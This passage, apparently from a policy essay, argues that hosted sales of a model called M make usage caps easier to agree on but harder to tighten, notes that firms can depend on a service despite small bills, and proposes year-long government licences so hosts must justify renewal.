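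Hosted sales probably make a cap easier to agree on but harder to tighten. The second effect matters if evaluators discover, three years in, that M is more dangerous than anyone thought. Bills are still small: Fried reports that the Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. But a company can depend on a service even if the bill is small. Governments could limit the problem by licensing M for a year at a time, so that the host has to make the case for renewal and customers have a reason to keep a substitute ready.
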